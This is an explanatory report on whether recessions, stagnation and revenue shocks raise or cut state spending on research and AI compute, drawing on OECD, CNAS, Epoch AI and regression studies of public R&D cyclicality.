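# How Economic Downturns Redirect State Technology Spending, and What That Implies for Compute Buildouts

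## Downturns, technology budgets and state-backed computing

Governments fund a good part of advanced technology from income that shrinks when the economy does. In a downturn, tax receipts fall and spending on unemployment benefits rises, so finance ministries look for things to cut. But they may also want to spend more to support the economy, and laboratories and supercomputers are among the things they can buy. A downturn could therefore either speed up state-backed frontier technology or reduce its funding. Since 2023, dozens of governments have begun to buy computing capacity for artificial intelligence, and any forecast of how much more they will buy has to include an assumption about how they spend in downturns.

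A downturn here means any sustained worsening of an economy. A recession is a fall in total output, which annual statistics record as negative growth in gross domestic product (GDP). Most rich countries had one in 2009, after the banking crisis of the previous autumn. Stagnation is a run of years with slow growth and no sharp fall, as in Japan for much of the 1990s, after property and share prices had collapsed. A revenue shock is a sudden loss of state income. The Soviet Union suffered one in 1986, when the price of oil, its chief export, roughly halved. A recession is usually short and tends to prompt emergency spending. Stagnation tends to prompt such spending repeatedly, so debt accumulates. A revenue shock reduces the money a state has to spend, often including the foreign currency it needs to import machines.

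Economists call spending procyclical if it rises and falls with the economy, countercyclical if it moves the other way, and acyclical if it does neither. Stimulus is extra spending or tax cuts meant to support the economy in a downturn. Consolidation, or austerity, is spending cuts or tax rises meant to reduce a deficit. A government may do both within a few years, so whether a downturn appears to raise or lower state technology spending can depend on the year examined.

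### How a state pays, and how fast it can stop

Most public research and development spending comes through the annual budget. Increases are slow. A ministry that wants a new machine in March usually has to bid in the next budget round and then wait for the financial year to begin. Cuts can come faster because a finance ministry can freeze uncommitted money, though salaries and signed contracts are largely exempt.

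A supplementary budget, which a parliament adds to the regular one during the year, can pass within weeks in an emergency. The money runs out unless the next regular budget takes over the programme, so it suits equipment better than research staff, who need paying again the following year.

Off-budget finance is state-directed money outside the annual budget, such as sovereign funds, state firms, guarantees and special bonds. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) uses the term "State-Corporate Fusion" for the approach of governments that work through investment funds and state-owned enterprises. A fund's board can commit billions without a parliamentary vote, and can reverse course almost as fast. Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, gives a Japanese example in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (2026). Japan Investment Corporation, a state-backed fund, took the chip-materials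 maker JSR private for $6 billion in 2024. By May 2026, with the AI boom lifting valuations across the chip supply chain, the fund was reportedly considering selling JSR. Such a fund could in principle buy in a slump, when assets are cheap, but only if its own income holds up, which it may not if the fund depends on oil revenue.

Tax relief is slow to introduce and slow to withdraw, since both normally require a law. In a recession, companies invest less and have smaller profits to set deductions against, so the relief tends to shrink even if the government doesn't cut it. Tax relief also has fairly little influence on data centres. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled an American data centre drawing 100 megawatts and worth about $10 billion over its life. Removing typical state tax incentives lowered that value by $338 million, and removing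 the right to immediately deduct equipment costs lowered it by $61 million.

### From announcement to operation

Public money for a large computer passes through several funding stages, and a figure means little unless the reader knows which stage it describes. For example, a hypothetical country decides to build a national AI supercomputer for $500 million, in two phases.

| Month | Event | Funding stage | Paid so far |
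|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The prime minister presents a $500 million plan | Announced | $0 |
| 8 | Parliament votes $300 million for phase one and leaves phase two to a later budget | Appropriated | $0 |
| 17 | The research ministry signs contracts worth $290 million for the building, the grid connection and the servers | Contracted | $15 million |
| 42 | The chips arrive and the ministry pays for them | Spent | $290 million |
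| 45 | Researchers run their first jobs on phase one | Operating | $290 million |

If a recession begins in month 24, the government will by then have announced $500 million for the machine, appropriated $300 million, signed contracts for $290 million and paid perhaps $30 million, and the machine will have no computing capacity yet. Phase two is unfunded, so the government can drop it by leaving it out of the next budget, without cancelling anything. A tracker that counts announcements may go on showing $500 million for years. The largest payment falls in month 42, possibly while the economy is still weak, so someone who looks only at cash can mistake it for countercyclical policy, although the government made the decision before the recession.

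The lags in this example are realistic. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large AI data centre takes between 22 months (the United Arab Emirates) and 42 months (Germany) from project approval to first operation, with the United States at 24 and Britain at 34. These figures exclude early site selection and permitting. They also note that the chips, the most expensive part, typically arrive at the end of construction. A government that cancels halfway through has therefore usually not yet paid for most of the machine, although how much it saves depends on the cancellation terms.

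Some projects stay at the first stage for a long time. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest for its "AI gigafactories", large computing clusters that it plans to support across the EU. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that construction had not begun on any gigafactory as of June 2026. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 of them by December.

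### What a compute buildout consists of

Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, together with the chips, buildings and power it needs. State-backed compute is the part that a government owns, pays for, guarantees or finances through a body it controls. This is somewhat broader than the "public compute" of Davies and Vipra (2025), who mean schemes that use government funds to give particular groups access to computing, either as hardware or as vouchers for private cloud services. The forms differ by country. In France a state agency, GENCI, buys and runs supercomputers, while India has a $600 million subsidy for purchases of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024). The OECD uses "public cloud" to mean commercial services open to any customer,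 so the term does not imply public ownership.

An ordinary research budget goes largely on salaries and grants, split into thousands of payments to people inside the country, so a minister who needs to save 5 percent can cut roughly that much. Spending on compute consists of a few very large purchases. A ministry can order fewer chips, but this does not reduce the cost of the building and the grid connection in proportion.

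Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite estimates that chips, servers and other IT equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an AI data centre, at prices that are similar around the world. Few countries make this equipment. Nvidia alone supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the state-backed infrastructure projects in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A country that makes no chips therefore sends well over half of its outlay to foreign suppliers, which weakens the case for compute as stimulus. If its currency falls, as is common in a revenue shock, the local price of the equipment also rises just when the state has less to spend.

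The supply of power determines how soon a computing site can start running. The site needs a grid connection or its own generators, and large transformers now take more than two years to arrive in North America. Once the site is running, however, electricity is a modest expense. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the IT equipment's yearly depreciation is about seven times the yearly power bill. A treasury looking to cut spending would therefore save much more by not ordering the next machine than by switching off a finished one.

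The hardware also becomes outdated quickly, and operators replace chips and servers every three to six years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which uses data on some 500 systems, found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year. Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the most powerful system of 2019, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, while xAI's Colossus, the most powerful in March 2025, cost about $7 billion.

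Dividing one of these growth rates by the other shows that the performance a dollar bought grew about 1.3-fold each year. A government that postpones an order by eighteen months therefore gets about 50% more performance for its money, while the leading systems have grown fourfold. If it wants a useful machine for its universities, waiting may be reasonable, since it loses eighteen months of use but gets a better computer. If it wants to keep its distance from the frontier constant, it would have to nearly double its spending every year. By that standard, a budget that stays flat through a stagnation is a deep cut, even though it won't appear as one in the accounts.

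### The present scale

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports the broadest count of government-backed AI projects. Its index listed 184 projects in 67 countries in mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Governments launched 41 of them in the first half of 2026, fewer than the 51 in the previous six months but more than in all of 2024. Infrastructure, meaning data centres, clusters and schemes that give access to compute, made up 80 percent of the new projects, up from 62 percent in the previous half-year. The rest were for AI models and national datasets. All ten countries that entered the index for the first time were lower- or middle-income economies, including Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay.

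CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes a project only if it has a documented government contribution and an explicit national aim. The contribution may be an appropriation, an investment by a sovereign fund or state firm, a land grant or a tax credit. Infrastructure projects need only $2 million of public money, where the budget is known. The index excludes most research grants and routine purchases of commercial AI services. It also leaves out the United States and China because it is meant to track other countries.

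That last omission is large. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts about 210 AI supercomputers under public or mixed public-private ownership up to 2025, including 85 in China and 41 in North America.

The 184 projects also vary widely in size, from a shared cluster at the University of Cape Town with a grant of about $4.2 million to Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 percent of the disclosed money, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, national totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. CNAS cautions that these sums combine announced plans, signed contracts, voted budgets and money already spent, because the source documents do not reliably separate them. The two-thirds share therefore reflects declared intentions as much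 as spending. Stanford HAI's count of AI supercomputers, which excludes planned systems because plans change, gives a rough indication of how wide the gap between the two may be. The Middle East and North Africa, home of some of the largest sums in the CNAS index, had three public or mixed systems in 2025, while Europe and Central Asia had 44. This is only weak evidence, since three large machines can have more computing power than forty small ones.

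This public spending is small compared with the private buildout. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that companies and governments together will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026. America's biggest technology companies account for about $670 billion of that. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the three months to late October 2026, more than five times the $20.4 billion that Stanford HAI counts in total American federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024.

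Pilz and colleagues estimate that governments and universities owned about 60 percent of the world's AI compute in 2019 and about 15 percent in early 2025, when companies owned about 80 percent and the rest had mixed ownership. Their data cover only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity, and they cover governments better than companies, so the true public share was probably lower. States kept buying over this period, but private capacity grew faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the total computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year and that of private clusters 2.7-fold. Extrapolating those rates from early 2025 would put the public share somewhat under a tenth by the end of 2026, but there seems to be no direct measurement for this year.

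According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held over 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese customers held just over 5 percent. Governments outside China therefore own at most roughly a quarter, and that share also includes the compute of smaller cloud companies and AI developers such as xAI. Governments can use more than they own by renting from any of these firms. Rented capacity is also the easiest kind to give up when money is short, because a government can let the contract lapse and has no data center to justify.

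## Why a downturn could raise or cut technology spending: the theory

How much a state spends on technology in a downturn depends on how much it spends altogether and on how it divides the money. As an identity:

technology spending = total state spending × technology's share of it

Suppose a government spends $100 billion a year, including $2 billion, or 2.0 percent, on technology. In a recession it cuts total spending by 5 percent but raises technology's share to 2.3 percent. Technology now gets 2.3 percent of $95 billion, or $2.185 billion, a rise of 9.25 percent. If the share had stayed at 2.0 percent, technology would have lost $100 million. The higher share adds $285 million, which comes out of other programmes. In this report, redirection means a change in technology's share of spending, and growth means a change in total spending.

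Since technology is such a small part of the budget, a slight shift in priorities towards it can offset a severe cut in total spending. In this example, a share of 2.11 percent would have been enough to offset the whole cut. In a stimulus year, technology spending can grow even if ministers give it lower priority. If the total rises 8 percent and technology's share slips from 2 percent to 1.9 percent, technology spending still grows by 2.6 percent.

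Technology spending as a percentage of GDP is a poor measure of either effect. If output falls 4 percent and the technology budget stays the same, the ratio rises by about 4 percent. *The political economy of public research* (Filippetti and Vezzani, 2020) makes this point about government spending in general, which peaks as a share of GDP in recessions partly because GDP has fallen.

The identity also applies within the technology budget. According to the OECD (2026), its members' government research budgets fell 4.1 percent in real terms in 2024, while the defence portion rose 1.2 percent. Defence's share of the total therefore grew by about 5.5 percent. Compute could gain in the same way. The OECD's *Research and development* chapter on public savings (2026) reports that Canada's 2025 budget put new money into research on AI, defence and energy while the government was setting multi-year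 reduction targets for its departments, including their scientific work.

### Stabilisation and the limits of borrowing

The oldest argument for spending more in a downturn is Keynesian. When households and companies cut back at once, they reduce each other's incomes, and a government that borrows and spends can put idle people back to work. *Public R&D investment in economic crises* (Pellens, Peters and colleagues, 2024) notes that some of this support is automatic in research, because public universities and institutes can't easily dismiss staff in a recession. But the Keynesian argument is about total spending, and repairing a school supports demand as well as funding a laboratory does, so technology benefits only if it has projects ready when the money becomes available.

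A downturn also reduces revenue. Besides lower tax receipts, Pellens and colleagues, drawing on a 2014 study by Kim, list weaker demand for government bonds and smaller profits from public enterprises. Suppose the same $100 billion government starts with a balanced budget. Revenue falls by $4 billion, benefits rise by $2 billion, and lenders will finance a deficit of only $3 billion, so the government must cut $3 billion from other spending. If pensions, salaries, interest and existing benefits commit $80 billion, it must cut the remaining $20 billion by 15 percent. Technology, if it takes an equal cut, loses $300 million. Total spending falls by just 1 percent, to $99 billion, but technology's share drops from 2.0 to about 1.7 percent, even though the government never decided that technology mattered less.

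The $3 billion borrowing limit forces the state to cut spending. If it could borrow $6 billion cheaply, it would not need to cut anything. Yet governments often enter a downturn without that room to borrow. In *Why is fiscal policy often procyclical?*, Alesina, Campante and Tabellini (2008) attribute this to voters' distrust of officials. Voters can see that the economy is booming but can't see how much of the extra revenue officials are stealing or wasting. They therefore demand tax cuts or new services straight away, so the government saves nothing and has to cut when the boom ends. The study found this procyclical pattern to be more pronounced in more corrupt democracies. Tornell and Lane (1999), cited by Pellens and colleagues, reach a similar result through a different mechanism, in which powerful groups compete for any surplus until it is gone.

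These explanations fit poorer countries with weak institutions better than rich ones. Pellens and colleagues cite earlier research that found general public spending across the OECD did not follow the business cycle. Poorer countries are becoming more relevant to compute, since the newest entrants to the CNAS index are all lower- or middle-income economies.

### Research is cheaper in a slump, but companies do less of it

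Another argument for spending more, which economists associate with Joseph Schumpeter, is that research costs less in lost production during a slump. Suppose a company moves ten engineers from its factory to its laboratory for a year. It gives up $3 million of sales in a boom but $2 million in a slump, because customers are buying less anyway. If the engineers are equally likely to discover something in either year, research is a third cheaper in the slump. Barlevy (2005), in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, supports that assumption by citing evidence that a given research effort does not seem to yield fewer patents in recessions.

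The argument that companies do more to improve productivity in slumps depends on that work taking something away from current production. In *Virtues of Bad Times* (1998), Aghion and Saint-Paul modelled companies as doing more of it in slumps when it reduces current output, and more in booms when its cost is independent of current output. Barlevy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, explains in *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models* (2004) that the second case arises if research uses purchased goods. He sets it aside because the main input to research is labour.

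The opportunity-cost argument supports hiring researchers in an ordinary recession much better than it supports buying chips, because purchased equipment makes up most of the capital cost of compute. A country's recession makes its engineers and electricians cheaper to employ, but it doesn't change the world price of a GPU. Only a slump in the AI industry itself would lower that price.

In practice, private research falls in recessions. Barlevy compared American spending on industrial research, and the number of scientists and engineers doing it, with the business cycle from 1954 to 2002. At least one of the two measures declined in almost every recession year. Economists have two main explanations.

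The first is credit. Research costs money now and pays off later, and in a recession companies have less cash and more trouble borrowing. *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment: evidence from France* (Berman, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) followed 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. Firms without credit constraints did more research in bad times, as Schumpeter's argument implies, but research fell sharply in recessions at the more constrained firms.

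In the United States, by contrast, Barlevy looked at listed companies with at least $50 million in cash or $150 million in net worth, which should have had little trouble paying for research. Their research spending followed the business cycle even more closely than that of listed companies in general. His explanation, published in full as *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007), is that rivals learn from an innovation and eventually displace the company that introduced it. A company that expects three years before this happens will not want to spend two of them in a slump, so it does its research when it can sell the result at once. Society would still be better off if the research took place in the slump, when it disrupts production least.

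Later work supports the finding that business research rises and falls with GDP more firmly than it supports either explanation. Sedgley, Burger and Tan (2018), in *The Symmetry and Cyclicality of R&D Spending in Advanced Economies*, found this pattern in data on 22 countries from 1982 to 2011, even after controlling for credit, so credit is probably not the only cause. If short-lived profits were the cause, as Barlevy proposes, research should be more procyclical in industries where products become obsolete quickly or patents protect poorly. An earlier study found this, but *The cyclicality of R&D investment revisited* (2019), a replication that handled missing data more carefully, did not, which weakens the evidence for Barlevy's explanation. In the replication, dependence on external finance still mattered.

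### Should the state fill the gap?

If companies cut research in recessions, a government may want to replace it. Pellens and colleagues point out that this follows only if public and private research are substitutes. A university laboratory can employ a chemist whom a company has laid off, but fewer companies will accept a grant in a recession if they must pay half the cost. Barlevy suggests subsidising private research in recessions, but warns that companies might take the subsidy and make little effort, which is hard to detect because research often fails anyway. He also doubts that easier credit would be enough, since even companies with plenty of cash cut back on research.

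In compute, the gap could be far too large for states to fill. Data-centre spending this year is almost $1 trillion, so a 10 percent fall would come to nearly $100 billion, about 28 times the price of Abu Dhabi's government cloud. States could at most protect particular users, such as universities. They might also find bargains, because companies that cancel orders free up chips and construction crews. *Product Cycle and the Industry Cycle* (2026), a theoretical letter about companies, concludes that those with financial slack may innovate in recessions, when competition and launch costs decline, while financially constrained ones wait for the expansion. By analogy, a state with a large sovereign fund could buy compute in an AI bust while an indebted neighbour delayed its purchase.

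### Rivals, new industries and short horizons

The remaining arguments are mostly political and concern technology's share. One is rivalry. Filippetti and Vezzani observe that large surges in research spending have often had a specific political purpose, such as the Manhattan Project or the race to the moon. Because a downturn at home doesn't pause a rival's programme, a government that fears falling behind has a reason to protect its research spending. That alone would make the spending acyclical. It would become countercyclical only if the downturn heightened the fear, or if the rival spent more in response to its own slump. According to the OECD, defence research budgets rose 11.5 percent in the European Union and 17.9 percent in Japan in 2024, while government research budgets as a whole fell.

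The search for new industries is more relevant to stagnation than to a short recession. After several years of slow growth, ministers may conclude that the old industries won't recover, and so fund new ones. Finland aims to raise total public and private research spending to 4 percent of GDP by 2030. According to the OECD, the government plans to pay for the new spending partly by cutting other support for households and businesses, including non-research subsidies.

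A downturn could also lead governments to cut research, because research pays off late. According to Pellens and colleagues, Kim argues that people and governments shorten their time horizons when the economy is uncertain, which presumably makes research the most vulnerable category in the budget. Filippetti and Vezzani add that politicians prefer projects whose benefits voters will notice before the next election and for which they can claim credit. Research does badly on both counts. Even in 2006, before any recession, Congress did not appropriate the money for President Bush's proposal to double basic research spending over ten years.

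Governments act on both sets of reasons at once. In an OECD survey with 39 responses, about a quarter of respondents reported savings on research in 2025 and 2026, and about a quarter were planning new research spending.

### Compute as stimulus

Spending on compute does less to support a weak economy in countries that make no chips, because much of the money goes abroad. If equipment accounts for 75 percent of the cost of a $500 million data centre and is all imported, only $125 million goes to domestic builders, electricians and suppliers. Most of the same sum spent on repairing schools would stay in the country. The construction jobs also end when the building is finished, and a data centre needs few permanent staff for its cost. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea would keep more of the money because their own companies design or make important parts of the hardware.

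Speed is a better argument, but only in some cases. A ministry that already has a suitable hall with spare power can commit a large supplementary budget in one contract, without recruiting anyone. Vouchers for commercial cloud services are faster still. A new site takes so long to build that many recessions would end before the machine ran. This delay reduces the site's value as stimulus less than one might expect, because construction, the domestic part of the spending, comes before the chips.

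Prestige could also protect compute when a government is cutting ordinary research grants. Filippetti and Vezzani contrast general public goods, for which a politician struggles to claim credit, with local projects such as a motorway. A supercomputer advances general research, but it also has a name, a location and an opening ceremony, so politically it may resemble the motorway. But prestige is a stronger reason to announce a machine than to finish one, since a minister can get much of the credit years before the largest payment is due. Hardware also becomes outdated quickly, so a government will have to decide whether to replace it at least once during a long stagnation. Replacing a machine brings less prestige, and the finance ministry can easily suggest waiting.

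On balance, compute looks like poor stimulus, but governments may still buy it in a downturn for other reasons. A rise in compute spending during a recession would therefore be weak evidence that the government was trying to stabilise the economy.

### Telling the arguments apart

| Argument | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Stabilisation | Technology spending rises with the rest of the stimulus, goes to things the state can buy quickly, and falls back in the recovery |
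| Filling the private gap | The state adds most in the fields where companies have cut most |
| Cheaper resources | The state hires more researchers when companies lay them off, and buys more equipment only when its price falls |
| Rivalry | Spending follows a rival's programmes, whatever the domestic economy is doing |
| New industries | Spending grows during a long stagnation and outlasts it, while support for older industries shrinks |
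| Lost revenue and borrowing limits | Cuts are deepest where borrowing is most expensive or revenue has fallen most, and other uncommitted spending suffers too |
| Short horizons | Technology loses more than other uncommitted spending, and slow research loses more than projects with an early opening date |

A single recession year will rarely show which explanation is correct, because stabilisation and rivalry can both raise spending in that year. They differ only in the recovery, when stimulus should end and spending driven by rivalry should continue. The cause of the downturn also matters. OECD (2023) reports that total research spending across the OECD grew by 1.8 percent in 2020, the first global recession on record in which it did not fall, and that government research budgets then fell by 3 percent in 2021. This pattern looks like stimulus, but a pandemic is also a reason to fund vaccine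 research in any economy.

For compute, the most informative case would be a country in recession while the AI industry boomed elsewhere. Chips would still be expensive and companies would still be building, so neither low prices nor a drop in private investment could explain a rise in state purchases. If the state also bought mainly imported hardware that arrived after the recession, stimulus would be an unlikely explanation too, and the most plausible remaining explanations would be rivalry or industrial ambition.

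## What cross-country statistics show

Most of the statistical evidence on how governments treat technology in a downturn concerns research spending, because international data on it go back far enough to cover several downturns, while data on state spending for compute do not. The most direct test, by Pellens and colleagues, uses data on 29 OECD countries from 1995 to 2019, with about 21 yearly observations for each country.

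The statistics measure public research spending in two ways. Budgeted spending is the amount a government committed to research in its final budget. Actual spending comes from surveys of the laboratories, universities and companies that did the work, and leaves out research done abroad. The two can differ, for example if a company abandons a project the state had agreed to co-finance.

### The basic equation

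For each country and year, the equation is:

ln(spending) = a + b₁ × ln(last year's spending) + b₂ × GDP growth + b₃ × ln(last year's GDP) + b₄ × last year's budget balance + b₅ × last year's debt + b₆ × last year's interest rate + country effect + error

Because spending is in logarithms (ln), b₂ gives the percentage change in spending that goes with one extra percentage point of GDP growth. If b₂ is positive, spending is procyclical. The country effect absorbs permanent differences between countries, such as a large defence research establishment, and the error term covers everything else. Brackets below mark estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

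| Term | Why it is there | Actual spending | Budgeted spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's spending | Salaries and multi-year grants carry over | 0.927 | 0.945 |
| GDP growth | The business cycle | 0.445 | 0.337 |
| Last year's GDP | Larger economies spend more | 0.122 | (0.026) |
| Last year's budget balance, % of GDP | Deficits limit new spending | 0.390 | 0.654 |
| Last year's debt, % of GDP | Debt creates pressure for consolidation | −0.046 | (−0.008) |
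| Last year's long-term interest rate | Borrowing costs | (0.098) | (0.068) |

One extra percentage point of GDP growth goes with about 0.45 percent more actual spending and 0.34 percent more budgeted spending. Pellens and colleagues infer that government spending turns out more procyclical than planned. That is possible, but the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the standard error of each, about 0.12.

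The method assumes that research spending does not affect GDP growth. The assumption matters little, since versions without it give estimates of 0.25 to 0.44 for actual spending.

The public finances matter as well as growth. If a government's deficit is larger by 1 percent of GDP, its research budget tends to be about 0.65 percent lower the following year. A bad year also has lasting effects, because each year's spending depends heavily on the last. If growth is one percentage point lower for a single year and the country never regains the lost output, the equation implies that, with the public finances unchanged, actual research spending is 0.45 percent lower in that year and about 0.6 percent lower two years later.

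Still, the business cycle explains only a small part of the yearly changes in research spending. The growth rate of actual spending had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and a version of the equation for growth rates accounts for about 9 percent of that variation.

The results also depend on who does the research. One percentage point of GDP growth is associated with 0.61 percent more public funding for research in state laboratories and 0.50 percent more for research in universities. Pellens and colleagues found no significant link for public funding of company research. They suggest that governments try to keep this support steady when companies are cutting their own research.

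### Recessions and the leading innovators

These are averages over good years and bad. When Pellens and colleagues estimated separate slopes for recession years, the link between GDP and research spending in those years was no longer statistically significant. They describe public research as acyclical in recessions, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish that. For actual spending, the slope in recessions is 0.28 with a standard error of 0.41, which is consistent with both zero and the slope of 0.49 in other years.

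The result that has attracted the most interest is that research spending in the countries with the strongest innovation records grows faster the deeper the recession. Pellens and colleagues sorted their sample by the 2020 Global Innovation Index, an international ranking based on 80 indicators. Nine countries in the sample were in the top ten: Switzerland, Sweden, the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Germany and South Korea. The finding rests on this group's negative slopes in recessions, which are −0.480 for actual spending (significant at the usual 5 percent level) and −0.600 for budgets (significant only at the 10 percent level).

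The table applies the slopes to a year in which GDP falls by 3 percent. Each effect is the difference in spending growth, in percentage points, from a year of zero GDP growth. The effects do not show whether spending rises or falls outright, because Pellens and colleagues report no constant for these regressions and no separate intercepts for the groups or for recession years.

| Group | Slope, actual spending | Effect | Slope, budgeted spending | Effect |
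|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | −0.480 | +1.4 | −0.600 | +1.8 |
| Followers, such as France and Japan | (0.857) | −2.6 | (0.231) | −0.7 |
| Moderate innovators, such as Italy and Spain | (0.363) | −1.1 | (−0.100) | +0.3 |

If the governments of a leader and a moderate innovator each spend $10 billion a year on research and GDP falls 3 percent, the leader's actual spending comes out $144 million higher than it would have been with zero growth, and the moderate innovator's $109 million lower. The margins of error are wide, with 95 percent intervals running from roughly $20 million to $270 million higher for the leader, and from about $400 million lower to about $190 million higher for the moderate innovator.

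A comparison with a normal year, in which GDP grows by 2 percent, is more useful for most purposes. In such a year, spending would have been higher than with zero growth by about $50 million in the leader and about $170 million in the moderate innovator. Relative to that year, the recession raises research spending by about $95 million in the leader and lowers it by about $280 million in the moderate innovator. More than half of that $280 million is an increase in spending that the country would have had in a normal year.

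In the same regression, each percentage point of GDP by which the budget balance worsens lowers the next year's growth in actual research spending by 0.44 points. If the recession worsens the balance by 4 percent of GDP, that growth falls by about 1.8 points, which more than cancels the leader's gain of 1.4. This is consistent with the European Union's experience. *Impact of the Crisis on research and Innovation Policies* (2013) reports that public research funding there was countercyclical from 2008 to 2010 and became difficult to maintain from 2011.

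However, the 0.44 is an average across all 29 countries, and leaders may be less sensitive to deficits. *The innovation channel of fiscal space* (Tomasone, Calò and Kraemer, 2026) covers 32 OECD countries from 1980 to 2020 and uses a budget balance that excludes interest payments and the estimated effect of the business cycle. In moderate innovators, a budget balance higher by 1 percent of GDP was associated with research budgets growing about 0.75 percentage points faster the next year. In leaders, the figure was 0.21 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

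### How solid is the result for leaders?

This result comes from very few recessions. An earlier version of the study, published by Pellens and colleagues in 2021, lists each country's recession years up to 2017. It covers eight of the nine leaders, since South Korea was not yet in the sample. Those eight had 16 recession years between them, including four in Finland and none in Switzerland. Most of the 16 probably fell during the financial crisis and its aftermath, so the result may largely reflect how a few governments responded to one event.

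The difference between the groups is also uncertain, even though the slope is negative for leaders and insignificant for moderate innovators. Assuming the estimates are independent, the gap between them is about 1.5 times its standard error, below the usual significance threshold of about two.

The 2021 version used a different ranking, the European Innovation Scoreboard, which put Britain and the Netherlands among the followers. Under that grouping, followers had the strongest countercyclical response, with a slope of −0.940 for actual spending. Six innovative countries outside the EU, including the United States, Japan and Switzerland, formed a separate group, which showed no significant response in recessions. The sign of the followers' slope therefore depends on which countries count as followers, and the evidence that US spending is countercyclical comes from pooling the country with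 northern Europe.

The ranking also dates from 2020, well after the recession. A country that protected its laboratories from cuts in 2009 may have ranked higher in 2020 partly for that reason, especially since the index includes research. If so, some countries are leaders because they kept spending through the recession, and using their current rank to predict that they will do so again is circular. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the leaders had long spent more on public research than the others.

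### Why other studies reach different answers

Kim (2014), in *Government R&D funding in economic downturns*, also grouped rich countries, but by how their economies work. The study covers 21 OECD countries from 1981 to 2011 and finds that government research funding was clearly countercyclical in "coordinated market economies", where companies, banks, unions and the state settle much of their business through long-term cooperation. Pellens and colleagues, who give 2008 as the end of Kim's data, report that funding was acyclical in the more market-based economies. By their account, the theory is that companies may opportunistically cut their own research when they expect public money to replace it, and that a government in a coordinated economy can prevent this more easily.

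Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden are in the countercyclical group in both studies, which makes the finding for northern Europe more credible. The classifications differ for Britain and the United States, which Kim counts as market economies and Pellens and colleagues count as leaders. They also differ for Japan, which is a coordinated economy in Kim's study and a follower in the other. Kim's data start 14 years earlier, so they include the recessions of the early 1980s and early 1990s. If they end in 2008, they miss the worst year of the financial crisis, and the two studies cover hardly any of the same recessions.

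In a simpler 2013 study, the economic geographer Makkonen compared the research budgets of the 27 EU members before the financial crisis and in 2010. Only Sweden and Britain had falling budgets before the crisis, but 12 countries did by 2010. More than three-quarters of members had cut most of the research budget categories in EU statistics. Makkonen concludes that research budgets are procyclical, but this depends partly on what counts as procyclical. Budgets in many other countries were still growing, only more slowly, which could equally count as countercyclical in a shrinking economy. The comparison also doesn't control for debt or deficits, and half the countries are in southern and eastern Europe, where the crisis hit budgets hardest.

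In *Government Support of Science and the Impact of the Crisis*, Tvrdoň and Verner (2022) studied 22 EU countries from 2005 to 2019, a period that includes both the financial crisis and the euro crisis. They found that government research spending was procyclical and slow to change, which is similar to the average result of Pellens and colleagues. Their sample does not include the United States, Switzerland or South Korea.

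Censolo and Colombo (2019) are often cited alongside these studies, but their work is mainly about private research. As Pellens and colleagues describe it, private research between 1999 and 2014 held up in downturns in nine "core" EU countries, but not in the south or among newer members. If companies in the core kept up their research, governments there had less of a gap to fill. Yet Pellens and colleagues and Kim found several of those governments to be countercyclical. This doesn't fit well with the theory that states step in where companies withdraw, and it suggests that some countries protect both public and private research.

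The newest estimates, by Tomasone and colleagues, agree with the older ones on whose funding changes with the economy. Total research budgets and spending in state laboratories rise and fall with GDP, while public funding of research in companies has no significant link to it.

### From research budgets to compute

Funding for state laboratories has the steepest slope in both studies, even though pay is their main expense and governments cannot change salaries much at short notice. A rigid payroll may prevent deep cuts but still allow small ones, because a government can leave posts vacant or let pay fall behind inflation.

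Compute has much less of this protection because a ministry buys it in a few large orders. The slopes for research therefore probably understate how far compute spending can move in either direction. The changes they imply are also small compared with the spending decisions that matter for compute. The leader's entire $144 million gain in the example would not have paid for Summit, the leading system of 2019.

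The statistics also record purchases of that size poorly. Pellens and colleagues removed observations in which research spending rose or fell implausibly fast compared with other countries in the same group and phase of the cycle. This is a sensible precaution against data errors, but a small country could produce such a change by buying or cancelling a large computer.

Research statistics exclude much state-backed compute. According to the OECD, research budgets exclude tax relief and any research that public enterprises finance from their market revenues. A sovereign fund's stake in a data centre usually does not count either, because most of a data centre's work is not research.

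These studies also have missing or incomplete data on some of the largest state spenders on AI. None covers China or the Gulf states, and Pellens and colleagues have data on Japan only from 2005.

Pellens and colleagues also left out the pandemic because they did not consider it a purely economic crisis. Public research spending rose significantly between 2019 and 2020 in the countries with data, so including that year might have made governments look more countercyclical.

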